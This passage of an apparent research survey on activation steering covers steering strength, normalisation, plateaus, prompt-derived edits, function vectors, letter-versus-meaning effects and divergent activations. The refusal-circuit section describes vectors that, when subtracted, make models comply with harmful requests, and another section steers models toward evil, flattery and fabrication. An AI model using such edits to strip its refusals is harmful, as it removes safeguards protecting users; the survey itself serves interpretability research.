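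*Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) compares steering at a fixed strength with two methods that control the steering more closely, using Qwen3.6-27B. As the fixed strength rose, the measured distance from the target grew to about 50 for honesty and 100 for compassion. With the other two methods, it reached only about 15 for honesty and stayed near zero for compassion. Coherence also fell at high fixed strengths.

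### Prompts that move the wrong way

Raising the strength won't help if the direction is wrong for a particular prompt. Braun measured how often this happens in Llama-2-7B-Chat, using his 36 datasets of multiple-choice questions. For each test question, he checked whether the edit raised the logit of the answer that matched the behaviour relative to the other answer. The edit shifted the logits the wrong way on 29 to 43% of the questions, depending on the style of training prompt.

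The share ranged from 3% to 50% across individual datasets. In the six most steerable datasets, the edit raised the logit difference by 2.12 to 3.15 on average, and 9.5% to 22.5% of questions moved the wrong way. In the six least steerable datasets, about half of the questions moved the wrong way.

Braun found that both the separation between the two groups of activations (d′) and directional agreement predicted these differences. Directional agreement is the average cosine similarity between the steering vector and the activation difference within each training pair. Datasets with higher agreement had larger average effects and fewer questions where steering had the opposite of the intended effect.

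The vectors' lengths show the same thing. The mean of the pairs' differences is as long as a typical difference if they all point the same way, but shorter if they point in different directions, because they partly cancel. The typical difference was about twice as long as the mean in the most steerable datasets and more than 4 times as long in the least steerable.

Even a ratio of 2 implies a lot of disagreement. If all the differences in a dataset have the same length, the average cosine similarity is 1 divided by the ratio, or 0.5. We can also work out how close the edit gets to the real activations. Adding the mean difference at strength 1 to the negative half of each training pair leaves this typical distance to the positive half, as a fraction of the original distance:

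√(1 − 1/ratio²)

The result is 0.87 for a ratio of 2 and 0.97 for a ratio of 4. So even for the most steerable behaviours, the edit closes only about 13% of the distance between paired activations. Part of the remaining distance may not matter, because if the matching answer is "A" in some pairs and "B" in others, each difference includes a change of letter that averaging correctly removes. Still, an edit can shift the answers in the desired direction while leaving the activations far from those it is meant to reproduce.

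Within each dataset, the differences varied fairly little in length. One strength would therefore suit most pairs if their directions agreed, which is why Braun blames direction rather than length. His evidence is correlational and comes from one model and one question format. In an earlier paper on the same experiments, *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) were unsure whether the findings would extend to methods that multiply the activation by a matrix, such as covariance matching. Even so, the ratio is quick to compute, and a high value is a reason to doubt the direction before spending time on a sweep.

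### What normalisation does to a large edit

Before an attention or MLP layer reads the residual stream, the model normalises it by rescaling each token's vector to a standard length. A large edit therefore shrinks everything else that the layer reads. Some versions also subtract the vector's average, and a learned weight multiplies each entry, but neither changes this effect.

Suppose we add an edit of length 20 at right angles to an activation of length 10. By Pythagoras, the new length is √(10² + 20²) = 22.4. Normalisation brings this back to the standard length, so the layer receives every feature in the original activation, including the names, grammar and topic, at 10/22.4, or about 45%, of its former strength.

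| Length of the edit, relative to the activation | Share left to the other features |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 89% |
| 1 | 71% |
| 2 | 45% |
| 5 | 20% |

Rescaling the edited activation to its original length doesn't help, because this shrinks the other features by the same factor. A shorter edit helps, and so does a swap, which removes the old value's vector and adds the new one. If the two vectors are about equally long, the activation's length hardly changes.

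An edit of fixed size has less effect where the residual stream has a larger norm, because normalisation shrinks the edit more there (*A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations*, 2026). The norm usually grows as layers add to the stream, so a strength tuned at an early layer may be too weak at a late one. Setting the strength as a fraction of the norm corrects for this.

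Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove that if the edit covers every token, then as its strength grows, the logits approach those of the normalised steering vector alone, regardless of the prompt. At a strength of 200, the most probable next tokens for a "joy" vector included "happiness", "ecstatic" and "laughter".

But normalisation can't explain all the damage from strong edits. In the calm-and-storm sweep, coherence had already declined by the time the edits reached their largest size, which was half the length of the residual stream vector. If an edit of that size were at right angles to the vector, normalisation would still leave the other features at 89% of their original size.

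### Activation plateaus

Small edits would avoid most of this shrinkage, but they often have little effect because later layers tend to damp small changes to an ordinary activation. The output barely changes until the edit passes a certain size. Researchers call the flat region around the original activation an activation plateau.

In *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) measured plateaus by rotating an activation towards a chosen direction without changing its length, usually at layer 2. They measured the response as the distance the activation at the second-to-last layer moved. The plateau-breaking angle is the smallest rotation that pushes this response past a threshold. They compared two directions and set the threshold at half the smaller of their maximum responses. For comparison, the edit of length 20 in the normalisation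 example rotates the activation by 63 degrees.

They expected a model to damp noise more than real features, and compared differences in means for attributes such as gender and wealth with mixtures of two such directions. In six models with 1.7 to 9 billion parameters, the pure directions left the plateau sooner. They quantified this by fitting an exponent p, which equals 2 when only the overall size of the change matters and is larger when particular directions matter more. The fitted p was about 2.3 for differences in means and about 2 for random directions.

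The effect is small. With two equally sensitive directions and an exponent of 2.3, an even mixture must be only about 5% larger than a pure direction to leave the plateau. This is evidence that the model treats some candidate features specially, but a well-chosen direction may still be damped.

Damping can remove small errors in the estimated direction, but it also hides a correct edit that is slightly too small. Someone who sees no change will usually raise the strength until the text changes, and can end up with a steering vector many times larger than any natural change.

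*Detecting the Disturbance* (2025) tracks an added vector through the later layers. The edited stream gradually becomes more similar to the unedited one, and the part of the change that lies along the added vector decays. Later layers adding the same material to both streams could explain the growing similarity, but not the decay. The paper uses the decay to help explain why vectors added at late layers fail to influence the output. But a late edit passes through fewer layers that could weaken it, so decay alone would suggest that late edits have more influence. The paper's other explanation, that too few layers remain to process the edit, is more convincing.

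### Writing a prompt as an edit

Most steering methods add the same vector, at the same strength, to every token they edit. Heyman and Vandeputte, in *Steer Like the LLM*, asked whether an ordinary instruction does anything similar to the activations. They took a question, added an instruction such as one to flatter the user, and let the model write a reply. Then they ran the same reply through the model again after the question alone. The difference between the two runs gives the instruction's effect at each token and layer:

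activation with instruction = activation without instruction + Δ

This is exact by definition, so any prompt can be written as an edit. It reduces to adding one constant vector under two assumptions:

- Δ points in the same direction at every token;
- Δ has the same length at every token.

The length assumption was false. In Llama-3.2-3B, the instruction changed some tokens strongly and others hardly at all. The largest changes tended to be at punctuation between sentences and at points where the reply could become more or less flattering. Clamping doesn't reproduce this pattern either, because it gives every token the same final amount of the feature.

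A constant edit can be worse than no edit. Suppose an instruction moves one token in ten by 10 units and the rest by 1, all in the same direction. A constant edit of 5 units halves the error at the strongly affected token, but it overshoots by 4 units at each of the other nine, where making no edit would leave an error of only 1 unit.

Heyman and Vandeputte kept the single direction **z** but let the strength depend on the token's own activation **h**:

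edited activation = **h** + α · max(0, **w**·**h** + b) · **z**

The weights **w** and the number b determine how strongly the edit applies to each token, and the user can still set the overall strength α. In one version, training makes the edited activations as close as possible to those of the prompted run. In another, it makes the prompted reply as probable as possible, without requiring the activations to match. The edit can apply at one layer or all layers.

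### How close the edits came to a prompted run

Heyman and Vandeputte measured fidelity by relative error, which is the relative distance from the previous section with the prompted run as the counterfactual run. An error of 1 therefore means that the edit is no better than not steering. They averaged the error over replies that the prompted model wrote.

Single-layer edits had errors above 1 at the edited layer, but the errors fell below 1 in later layers. In examples from Llama-3.2-3B, a constant edit at layer 16 had begun to produce the prompt's uneven pattern by layer 26. The later layers seem to turn an unnatural change into a more natural one, at least partly. Measuring the error only at the edited layer would make these edits look worse than their later effects justify, and measuring it only near the output would miss the unnatural activations in between.

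Edits at every layer did much better. Heyman and Vandeputte trained these edits to match activations, using token-specific strengths. From layer 10 onwards, the edits came closer to the prompted run than a reworded prompt asking for the same trait did.

Averaging could account for some of this impressive result. The training data included five instructions for each trait. If their activations scatter independently around a common centre, two instructions are typically √2 times as far from each other as either is from the centre. An edit that hit the centre would then have about 71% of the error of an equivalent prompt, even if it captured nothing specific to any one instruction.

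A prompted run is only one possible counterfactual for a tone of voice. Researchers who report fidelity should therefore say which prompt they used and how much its outputs differ from those of equivalent prompts, since an edit is unlikely to match all of these outputs more closely than they match each other.

The test also fixes the text of the reply. When an edited model writes freely, an early difference can change everything that follows, so low errors on fixed replies don't guarantee similar conversations.

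### Persona and AxBench scores

Heyman and Vandeputte next tested free generation, with three traits that they had not used to tune the method: evil, flattery and making things up. A judge model scored each reply from 0 to 100 for the trait and for coherence. To compare methods fairly, they searched for the overall strength that gave each method an average coherence of 80, and then for the strength that matched the prompted model's coherence. These are the trait scores for Llama-3.2-3B:

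| Method | At coherence 80 | At the prompted model's coherence |
|---|---|---|
| Mean difference, constant strength, one layer | 46.1 | 28.9 |
| Trained vector, constant strength, one layer | 79.3 | 57.4 |
| Trained vector, token-specific strength, one layer | 91.1 | 66.8 |
| Trained vectors, constant strength, all layers | 98.9 | 95.8 |
| Trained vectors, token-specific strength, all layers | 98.6 | 92.5 |
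| Prompt | – | 91.5 |

All the trained edits in the table were trained to match activations. Most of the gain from 46.1 to 91.1 came from training the vector, which alone raised the score to 79.3. Varying the strength by token added another 12 points. With edits at all layers, a constant strength did slightly better than a token-specific one on this model. The constant-strength edit also produced activations fairly close to the prompted run's, perhaps because the model itself redistributes the change among tokens.

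On the other two models, token-specific edits at all layers again matched the prompted model's coherence. On Llama-3.1-8B they scored 96.4, against 95.7 for prompting, and on Qwen2.5-7B they scored 83.9, against 71.6. The extra 12 points on Qwen would help someone who wants the trait, but they also mean that the edit overshoots the prompted run as a copy of it. The training data may have contributed, since Heyman and Vandeputte had removed replies in which the prompt failed to produce the trait.

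AxBench covers a much wider range of concepts. Wu and colleagues originally found that prompting beat every steering method, averaging 0.894 out of 2 compared with 0.239 for the difference in means. Linear probes detected the concepts about as well as the difference in means did, but averaged only 0.098 when used for steering. The table adds Heyman and Vandeputte's results on the two sets of 500 concepts they used. All single-layer edits are at layer 20.

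| Method | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 0.731 | 1.075 |
| SAE feature, one layer | 0.151 | 0.191 |
| Difference in means, one layer | 0.178 | 0.322 |
| Token-specific strength, one layer, trained on outputs | 0.618 | 0.667 |
| Token-specific strength, one layer, trained on activations | 0.367 | 0.900 |
| Constant strength, all layers, trained on activations | 0.783 | 1.053 |
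| Token-specific strength, all layers, trained on activations | 0.871 | 1.120 |

The best edits now slightly outperform prompting, so the original ranking no longer holds for steering in general. It still holds for a plain difference in means at one layer, the method most people try first.

The higher totals come from putting more of the concept into the output. On Gemma-2-2B, the best edit had a concept score of 1.064, compared with 0.719 for prompting, but its score for relevance to the instruction was lower, at 1.427 compared with 1.760. On Gemma-2-9B, the concept score was 1.202 for the best edit and 1.055 for prompting, while relevance was 1.743 and 1.858. So even where the totals were close, the edited models behaved differently from the prompted ones.

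Good performance from steering at all layers also tells us little about any single layer. Heyman and Vandeputte found that the constant and token-specific versions learned quite different vectors, even at layers where both came close to the prompted activations. Training adjusts all the vectors together, so one layer's vector can compensate for what another adds. They recommend studying a prompt's effect at a particular layer by replacing it there and leaving the rest of the prompted run intact.

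### Instructions that need more than one direction

Tests with formatting instructions showed the limits of a single direction. Heyman and Vandeputte used tasks where a script checks whether the answer follows an instruction, such as writing in lower case, avoiding commas or answering in a given language. They gave the edited model the request without the formatting instruction and fixed the overall strength at 1 instead of tuning it.

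| Share of instructions followed | Phi-3-mini | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|
| No edit or instruction | 11.9% | 11.4% |
| Constant strength, one layer, trained on outputs | 11.6% | 13.4% |
| Token-specific strength, one layer, trained on activations | 29.3% | 47.5% |
| Token-specific strength, one layer, trained on outputs | 62.8% | 66.1% |
| Prompt | 72.5% | 85.7% |

A constant edit at one layer barely worked, so varying the strength by token mattered far more for instructions than for personality traits. But for several kinds of instruction, training hardly reduced the difference from the prompted activations. This suggests that the effect of these instructions doesn't lie along one direction, even if the strength varies.

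Training on outputs then gave better results than matching activations, because it could use any change that made the right reply more likely. As with DAS, the resulting edit may work through a pathway that the model doesn't normally use.

Some failures occurred because five kinds of instruction include a detail that changes from case to case, which the direction can't supply. For example, a direction for "write in sections" can't specify how many sections to write. With these five kinds excluded, edits trained on outputs and applied at all layers beat prompting on three of the four models tested. On the fourth, Gemma-2-9B, the edits scored 78.1% and prompting scored 85.4%.

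## Testing whether the edit changes the feature or only pushes the answer

An edit that makes a model answer "Mike" may have changed the name the model has stored, or it may only have raised the score of the word "Mike". Comparing that one answer with the counterfactual run can't show which happened.

Changing the text after the edit can show whether the edit changes the feature or only pushes the answer. Suppose someone edits the activation at the word "Mary", near the start of the prompt, to represent "Mike" instead. The next word should then be "Mike" if the prompt ends with "John gave a book to", and "John" if it ends with "Mike gave a book to". An edit that only raised the score of "Mike" would get the second ending wrong.

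This test works only if the model still has computation to do after the edit. Hardly any remains after the outputs of the name mover heads on the final token, where swaps usually agreed with patched runs. Those heads write the answer itself, so a correct edit there could only raise the score of "Mike".

### Flipping a hidden sign

To test this, Shih, Winnicki and Darve trained Qwen2.5-Coder-7B to read a list of moves and write the state after each one in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* Every move has a known rule, so they could work out exactly what should follow from a changed state.

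One version of the task uses the quaternions, a number system in which i × j = k but j × i = −k. The eight states are 1, i, j and k, each with a plus or minus sign. Each move multiplies the current state on the left by i, j, −i or −j. The model writes one letter for the number and another for the sign. The sign depends on the order of the moves, so the model has to keep track of it.

Suppose the model has just written the state j. The edit flips the sign inside the model, so that the activation stands for −j while the text still shows j. The right next state then depends on the move:

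| Next move | From j | From −j |
|---|---|---|
| Multiply by i | k | −k |
| Multiply by j | −1 | 1 |

After the edit, the next sign should be minus for the first move and plus for the second. An edit that just made the model more likely to write "minus" would get only the first one right.

The edit is a swap between two average activations, restricted to a small part of the space:

edited activation = **h** + Π[**μ**(−j) − **μ**(j)]

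Here **μ** is the average activation for a state, and Π projects onto a subspace of up to 16 dimensions, estimated from the differences between plus and minus states. Shih and colleagues applied the edit at layer 12 of 28, on the token that shows the sign, after giving the model a correct record of the states so far.

The model's next sign followed the edited state in 80% of cases. It did so in 91% of cases in a second version of the task, whose states are the eight rotations and reflections of a square. With edits of the same dimension in a random subspace, or outside the chosen subspace, the next sign followed the edited state in only about 2% of cases, so the model almost always kept its original next sign. Replacing the whole activation with the average activation for the new state worked no better than the small edit. One dimension was enough for the quaternions, and two were enough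 for the square.

A probe could read the sign perfectly at the edited token in every model tested, because the sign is printed there. But the edit had no effect beyond chance in the original Qwen model or in a version trained to give only the final state.

To check that the result depended on the move, Shih and colleagues looked at cases where two different moves from the edited state lead to opposite signs. They measured how often the model gave the sign for the actual move, minus how often it gave the sign for the other one. The difference was 0.57 for the quaternions and 0.68 for the square. With only two possible signs, the model was right about 79% of the time for the quaternions and 84% for the square.

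The inserted activation might also have already contained the next answer. Shih and colleagues therefore copied activations from real runs in the desired state, choosing runs whose next sign conflicted with the one the current move required. The model followed the current move in 80% of cases for the quaternions and 90% for the square.

In a repeat of the experiment with Mistral-7B, the next sign followed the edit in 93% and 94% of cases. The differences in the test with two moves were 0.85 and 0.84. The paper also reports differences of 0.85 and 0.89 for conflicting continuations, but converting the 93% and 94% scores into differences gives exactly these values (for example, 0.9265 − 0.0735 = 0.853), so they seem to restate the same measurement rather than add evidence.

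The results were weaker for the quaternions when the Qwen model wrote the earlier states itself. Among runs that were correct up to the edit, the next sign followed the edit in 66% of cases for the quaternions, below the 70% threshold that Shih and colleagues had set in advance, and in 90% for the square. The final answer matched the edited state in 72% and 85% of cases, respectively. But once the model has written a changed sign, it can read that sign from its own text, so the later answers don't show that the internal change lasted.

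Shih and colleagues also traced how the edit reached the next state. For the quaternions, blocking one attention connection at layer 22 removed 94% of the effect. For the square, blocking four connections removed 69%.

Together, these results are strong evidence that the edit changed a value the model computes with. But the model had this value because Shih and colleagues trained it to write out every state. An ordinary model may not store a name or a tone of voice as neatly.

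### Follow-up tasks for features without a rule

Few features have a multiplication table that determines what should happen next. In *Hidden APIs in Language Models*, Ma, Luo and colleagues (2026) instead use various follow-up tasks, such as comparing, inverting or combining relations described in the prompt. They record an activation before choosing the follow-up task, then compare activations by the outputs they lead to.

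The same idea could measure the fidelity of an edit:

distance = average over follow-ups of JS(counterfactual output, edited output)

JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric measure related to KL divergence. An edit that only pushes one answer might do well on the follow-up that asks for that answer but should do badly on the others.

Ma and colleagues used their measure to test whether Qwen2.5-1.5B and Llama-3-8B have one compact code that serves many follow-ups, or separate codes for each. The shared code gave the shortest description of the data, but not a very accurate one. Activations rebuilt from it differed from the originals by an average of 0.34 in Qwen and 0.33 in Llama, on a scale whose maximum is 0.69 with natural logarithms.

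The method was also tested on 16 small models built with known structures, and it identified 14 correctly. It wrongly found a shared code in one of the 12 models that had none. The method is a reasonable way to look for a reusable feature, but a positive result still needs checking with edits.

### Vectors that start a task

Some steering vectors make a model perform a task instead of changing a value. Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, showed how to make them from prompts with worked examples, such as words paired with their opposites. They shuffled the answers so that the examples no longer demonstrated the task. They then found the attention heads whose average outputs, copied from the correct prompts, did most to restore the right answer. A function vector is the sum of those averages:

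**v**(task) = sum over chosen heads of (average output on correct prompts)

Todd and colleagues used 10 heads in the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J and 100 in the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2. Adding the vectors to GPT-J raised its average accuracy on six tasks from 5.5% to 57.5% when the prompt contained no examples. These figures cover only questions the model could answer when given ten examples.

The same antonym function vector produces different words for different inputs, so it can't simply be pushing one answer. Todd and colleagues concluded that function vectors trigger a procedure the model already has. The vectors worked much worse when added at late layers, which fits this explanation because fewer layers remained to carry out the task.

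Function vectors may work in different ways in different models. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (Nadaf, 2026) tested a simpler vector on 12 tasks and six models. This vector is the difference in means between prompts with and without worked examples. Nadaf also used the logit lens to look for the answers in the intermediate activations. In 10 of the 72 task-model combinations, steering worked even though the lens almost never revealed the right answer at any layer of the unedited model.

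That alone is not very surprising, because the unedited model may not have been attempting the task. Nadaf also applied the lens after steering, which is more informative. In Mistral, the vectors could make the answer much easier to read from intermediate activations. In Llama and Gemma, they barely changed how easy it was to read on these tasks, although steering worked just as well.

### Function vectors at natural size

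If a function vector recreates the activation that worked examples normally produce, then copying the real activation should also work, and so should a function vector no larger in norm than the change the examples cause. Shih and colleagues tested both predictions on present-to-past conversion in Qwen2.5-7B and English-to-Spanish translation in Llama-3.1-8B.

The original prompts had ten examples with shuffled answers, and the counterfactual prompts had the same examples with the correct answers. Shih and colleagues measured how much each intervention raised the log probability of the right answer relative to a wrong one. They divided this by the gain from a reference patch, which replaced the final token's activation at the chosen layer and every later layer. With the reference patch, each model made the right choice on all 64 test prompts.

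| Change at the final token | Qwen, past tense | Llama, Spanish |
|---|---|---|
| Real activations at all remaining layers | 100% | 100% |
| Real activation at one layer | 1.4% | −1.5% |
| Function vector at its working strength | 54% | 82% |
| Function vector at natural size | 0.7% | 1.7% |

At their working strengths, the vectors were 77 times as long as the median natural change in Qwen and 26 times as long in Llama, so these edits did not recreate the activation that correct examples produce at that layer.

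If the effect were proportional to the size of the edit, a natural-sized edit in Qwen would have an effect of 0.7% (54% divided by 77), which is about as small as the effect measured. In Llama, the same calculation gives 3.2%, about twice the measured effect. Neither model shows any sign of a natural-sized edit switching the task on.

The one-layer patch may have failed because it came too early in the model. Shih and colleagues added the vectors after layer 7 in Qwen and layer 8 in Llama, but the heads that supplied them were at layers 16 to 18 in Qwen and layer 13 in Llama. In an ordinary run, these heads bring information about the task to the final token. A patch several layers earlier may have little task information to copy, and the heads will then read the shuffled examples, which the patch left unchanged.

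Nadaf found layers where patching fully restored the answer on tasks with strong steering. But a patch at a late enough layer may copy the answer itself. A better test would copy the activation from a prompt about one word into a prompt about another, such as from an antonym prompt about "hot" into a prompt about "big". The model should then answer "small" if the activation carries the task, or "cold" if it carries the answer.

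### Other directions of the same length

An edit 77 times the natural size might work for reasons unrelated to its direction. Shih and colleagues therefore scaled other directions to the length of the function vector and measured their effects in the same way.

| Direction | Qwen, past tense | Llama, Spanish |
|---|---|---|
| Function vector for the task | 54% | 82% |
| Natural change for the same prompt | 61% | −10% |
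| Average natural change on other prompts | 61% | 9% |
| Function vector for another task | 67% | −3% |
| Random direction | 18% | −32% |

In Llama, only the task's own vector clearly worked, but in Qwen three other directions, including the vector for a different task, worked at least as well. Comparing the past-tense vector only with the random direction would have made it look much more specific than it was.

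The scoring method may have inflated the other directions' scores. Each wrong answer came from the same set as the right answers, so in the past-tense task the model had to choose between the past tenses of two different verbs. A vector could raise the score by making the model attend to the right verb, even if it did nothing to select the past tense.

Shih and colleagues also tested whether the model converts a function vector into a lasting task state. They added the vector at the usual layer and subtracted it at a later one. In all 14 cases, the task-specific effect disappeared unless they subtracted the vector late in the network, between layers 22 and 24 in Qwen and 18 and 25 in Llama. They therefore found no evidence that the model quickly formed a task state that lasted without the vector. However, the layers in between may have weakened the added vector. Subtracting its full length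 would then leave a push in the opposite direction, which could hide a task state that had formed.

### Reassigning the right answer

A function vector might instead carry a general signal for "the correct answer". To test this, Shih and colleagues gave each model two arbitrary answer labels and switched which one was correct, keeping the underlying task the same. Without steering, Qwen followed the assignment in 93% of pairs and Llama in 70%.

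Let g₀ be the vector's effect on the score of label 0 minus the score of label 1 when label 0 is correct, and g₁ the same effect when label 1 is correct. They separated the two possible influences as follows:

effect that follows correctness = (g₀ − g₁) / 2

effect tied to the label itself = (g₀ + g₁) / 2

A signal for the correct answer would make the first number positive, but it was −0.32 in Qwen and −0.25 in Llama. The second number was −1.09 in Qwen, so the vectors pushed the model towards label 1 whichever label was correct. In Llama, the second number was 0.23.

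This rules out a general "correct answer" signal but not a task signal. There is no obvious reason a vector for producing Spanish words would help a model choose between arbitrary labels.

Shih and colleagues ran the natural-size test on one task and one layer in each model, chosen because steering worked well there. The difference between Qwen and Llama could therefore come from the task, the layer or the steering strength rather than the model. They also edited only the final token, so a natural task state could still exist at other tokens or layers, or be spread across several.

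### Meaning or letter

Multiple-choice questions make it easy to confuse a feature with an answer. If "expected" was always option C in the examples used to make a vector, the vector may push the model toward the concept, the letter or both. A test that keeps "expected" at C can't distinguish between these effects.

In *What Does Activation Steering Control?*, Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026) kept the vector fixed and changed which letter stood for which label. They used NormBank, a dataset that labels behaviour as taboo, normal or expected depending on the situation. For example, cooking food on a boat is expected of the chef but taboo for the engineer. They made difference-in-means vectors with A for taboo, B for normal and C for expected, then tested them under all six assignments of labels to letters.

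Suppose a vector is meant to move the model from "taboo" to "expected", and the answer letters are reassigned so that A means expected, B means taboo and C means normal. If the vector controls the meaning, the score of A should rise relative to B. If it controls the letters from the original examples, the score of C should rise relative to A.

The table gives the average effects on these score differences in four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, after subtracting the effects of random vectors of the same length. The averages include vectors for all three pairs of labels.

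| Meanings of A, B and C | Effect along the old letters | Effect along the meanings |
|---|---|---|
| Taboo, normal, expected (original) | 4.63 | 4.63 |
| Expected, taboo, normal | 3.00 | −0.33 |
| Normal, expected, taboo | 3.07 | −0.97 |
| Normal, taboo, expected | 3.56 | 0.56 |
| Taboo, expected, normal | 4.13 | 2.18 |
| Expected, normal, taboo | 3.19 | 0.02 |

The two explanations predict the same result with the original letters, and there the vector looks very successful. Under every other assignment of letters to answers, the vector's effect along the old letters was larger than its effect along the intended meaning, and in two cases it moved the model away from that meaning.

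However, the vectors probably carried some meaning as well. If a vector only pushed letters, raising one, lowering another by the same amount and leaving the third alone, its average effect along the meanings would be about −1.5 when all three labels moved, and zero across the three assignments that swapped only two. The measured averages were both higher, at −0.65 and 0.92.

Gao and colleagues then separated the letter from its position on the page. They combined the six assignments with six row orders and three sets of symbols (A/B/C, X/Y/Z and 1/2/3), making 108 conditions. They treated C, Z and 3 as equivalent because each is the third symbol in its set. The effect followed the symbol more than the row in all four models. It also followed the symbol more than the meaning in Llama, Mistral and Gemma, but in Qwen it followed the meaning more, by 2.20 to 1.55.

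Changing the symbols weakened the effect in every model. In Mistral, it fell from 4.68 with A/B/C to 0.97 with X/Y/Z and 0.32 with 1/2/3. Much of the effect was therefore specific to the original letters, although some carried over to other symbols in the same list positions.

### Where the letter effect comes from

Gao and colleagues took these vectors from the last token before the answer. Similar positions worked best in earlier comparisons of steering vectors, but by that token the model has already processed the answer options. When they took the vectors from the end of the scenario, before the options appeared, the letter effect fell by 98%. The effect along the meanings stayed near zero, so moving the extraction point did not produce a useful vector for the concept.

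They also looked for the part of each steering vector that affected the choice of letter. For each prompt, they calculated how the difference between two letters' logits responded to small changes in the activation. They used these gradients to find a subspace of 4 to 16 dimensions that captured most of this sensitivity. The part of the steering vector inside this subspace made up 15.4% of the vector's squared length but produced 96.3% of the letter effect, while the rest of the vector produced 1.0%.

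Gao and colleagues reduced the problem by balancing the examples. They made vectors under all six assignments, averaged them and restored the original length. Over the 108 conditions, the advantage of the symbol over the meaning changed from 0.58 to −0.96, so the balanced vectors favoured the meaning on average, though Mistral still slightly favoured the symbol. The effect dropped from 4.62 to 1.26 with the original letters but rose from 2.85 to 3.91 when the model answered with the label words. Much of the original vectors' apparent success had therefore come from the letters.

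The tendency to follow letters depends on the task as well as the model. Three of the four models showed it on MNLI, a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another, while Qwen again followed meaning more. On Social Chemistry 101, which labels actions as bad, ok or good, the average effect followed meaning more than letters under every new assignment. Gao and colleagues used different layers and a different strength in that test, which may also have contributed to the difference.

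Changing the letters still leaves the model answering a multiple-choice question. Gao and colleagues also tested published steering vectors in open-ended conversations with two Llama 2 chat models. The refusal vectors strongly shifted the models towards the refusing option in multiple-choice questions, but did not increase refusals in free text. The vectors for sycophancy, or excessive agreement with the user, did not raise the multiple-choice score, but increased sycophancy in free text by 1.1 points on a 10-point scale.

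### Which components carry a refusal edit

Tracing an edit through the model can reveal more about how the edit works. Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha did this for refusal vectors in *What Drives Representation Steering?*, using Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen 3 8B. Adding these vectors makes the models refuse harmless requests, and subtracting them makes the models comply with harmful ones.

The researchers compared edited and unedited runs on the same text and used gradients to estimate which connections between components carried the difference. They then ran the model again, letting the edit change only the most important connections and holding the rest at their unedited values. Changing about 8 to 11% of the connections recovered 85% of the edit's effect on the logit difference between the token the edited model preferred and the token the unedited model preferred.

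In Gemma and Llama, they repeated this with three kinds of refusal vector. One was the difference in means, one was trained to predict example replies, and one was trained to make one kind of reply more likely than another. The vectors had cosine similarities of only 0.10 to 0.42, but their circuits shared about 90% or more of their connections. A circuit found for one vector also recovered most of the effect of the others, while random circuits twice as large recovered less than 10%.

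This fits Venkatesh and Kurapath's argument that different vectors can have similar effects, since these three may differ mostly in entries that have little effect. Cheng and colleagues set about 85 to 96% of the entries to zero, depending on the model, and kept most of the effect on refusal. The remaining entries overlapped more between the three vectors than chance would predict.

An edit could affect which positions each attention head attends to and what information it takes from them. Cheng and colleagues froze each of these at its unedited values and measured how much steering success fell, averaged over the three models and both directions of steering.

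| What they removed from the edit | Average loss in steering success |
|---|---|
| Changes in where heads look | 9 percentage points |
| Changes in what heads read | 64 percentage points |
| The added vector's direct effect on what heads read | 47 percentage points |
| The added vector's direct effect on the MLPs | 45 percentage points |

Part of this pattern follows from adding the same vector to every token. Ignoring normalisation, a head with attention weights a₁, a₂ and so on reads:

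Σ aᵢ(**h**ᵢ + α**s**) = Σ aᵢ**h**ᵢ + α**s**

The attention weights sum to 1, so the head receives the same α**s** whichever positions it attends to. It applies a fixed transformation to this vector and adds the result to the residual stream. Normalisation changes the size of this contribution but not its direction.

Much of the refusal edit therefore works by adding the same vectors whatever the prompt. When Cheng and colleagues converted some of these vectors into token scores, the top tokens included "prohibition" and "forbidding". This looks more like a general push towards refusal than a change to a stored judgment about the request, although later layers could still combine the push with information from the prompt.

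In the name task, by contrast, the S-inhibition heads change where the name movers attend, so freezing attention should block much of the effect of editing the S-inhibition signal. The refusal result may also not apply to edits at a single token, because how much of the added vector a head receives could then depend on where it attends.

Cheng and colleagues studied only refusal, at one layer per model. They compared edited runs with unedited runs, but not with the model's ordinary refusals of harmful requests. The three vectors may share a circuit because the model normally uses it to refuse, or only because it easily turns changes at the edited layer into refusal words.

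## Checking for internal states that natural inputs never produce

An edit can produce the right answer through computation that the model never does on ordinary text. The risk is obvious for a function vector 77 times as long as the natural change, but edits of normal size along a correct direction can have the same problem. The later layers learned from activations produced by real text, so they may not process other activations correctly.

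The counterfactual prompt is an ordinary input, so the activation it produces is natural by definition, and a perfect edit would reproduce that activation exactly. If no prompt could produce the edited activation, it must differ from the counterfactual activation at that site. This difference may or may not affect the output.

### How two natural activations make an unnatural one

Grant and colleagues use a circle to show how an edit can create an internal state that natural inputs never produce. Suppose the natural activations for some class fill a disc of radius r. Measured from the centre, the points (r, 0) and (0, r) both lie on the edge. An edit that takes the first coordinate from one point and the second from the other gives (r, r), which is √(r² + r²) = 1.41r from the centre. This point is outside the disc, even though each coordinate is within its normal range.

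For almost any shape that natural activations form, swapping coordinates between them can produce a state outside that shape. Grant and colleagues prove that the only convex shape (one without dents or holes) for which swaps are always safe is a box with its sides parallel to the axes, because only there can every allowed value of one coordinate occur with every allowed value of the others. DAS swaps coordinates after choosing new axes, so it is safe only if the natural activations form a box along those axes.

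They call an edited activation divergent if it falls outside the natural activations of the class it is supposed to join. (This has nothing to do with KL divergence.) They looked for divergence in three methods:

- mean-difference edits at every layer of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, using 100 contexts and four token positions;
- 2,000 activations from layer 25 of the same model, as rebuilt by an SAE;
- 1,000 activations edited with DAS in a 7-billion-parameter model based on Llama.

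The measure was the earth mover's distance, roughly the smallest average distance that one set of activations has to move to match another. With all three methods, the altered activations were further from the natural ones than two natural sets were from each other. This was true of the SAE even when no feature was changed, so replacing an activation with its SAE reconstruction moves it slightly away from the natural ones before any edit is made. Mean-difference edits and DAS can still have high behavioural accuracy, so these distances don't show that the methods fail.

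### Harmless and pernicious divergence

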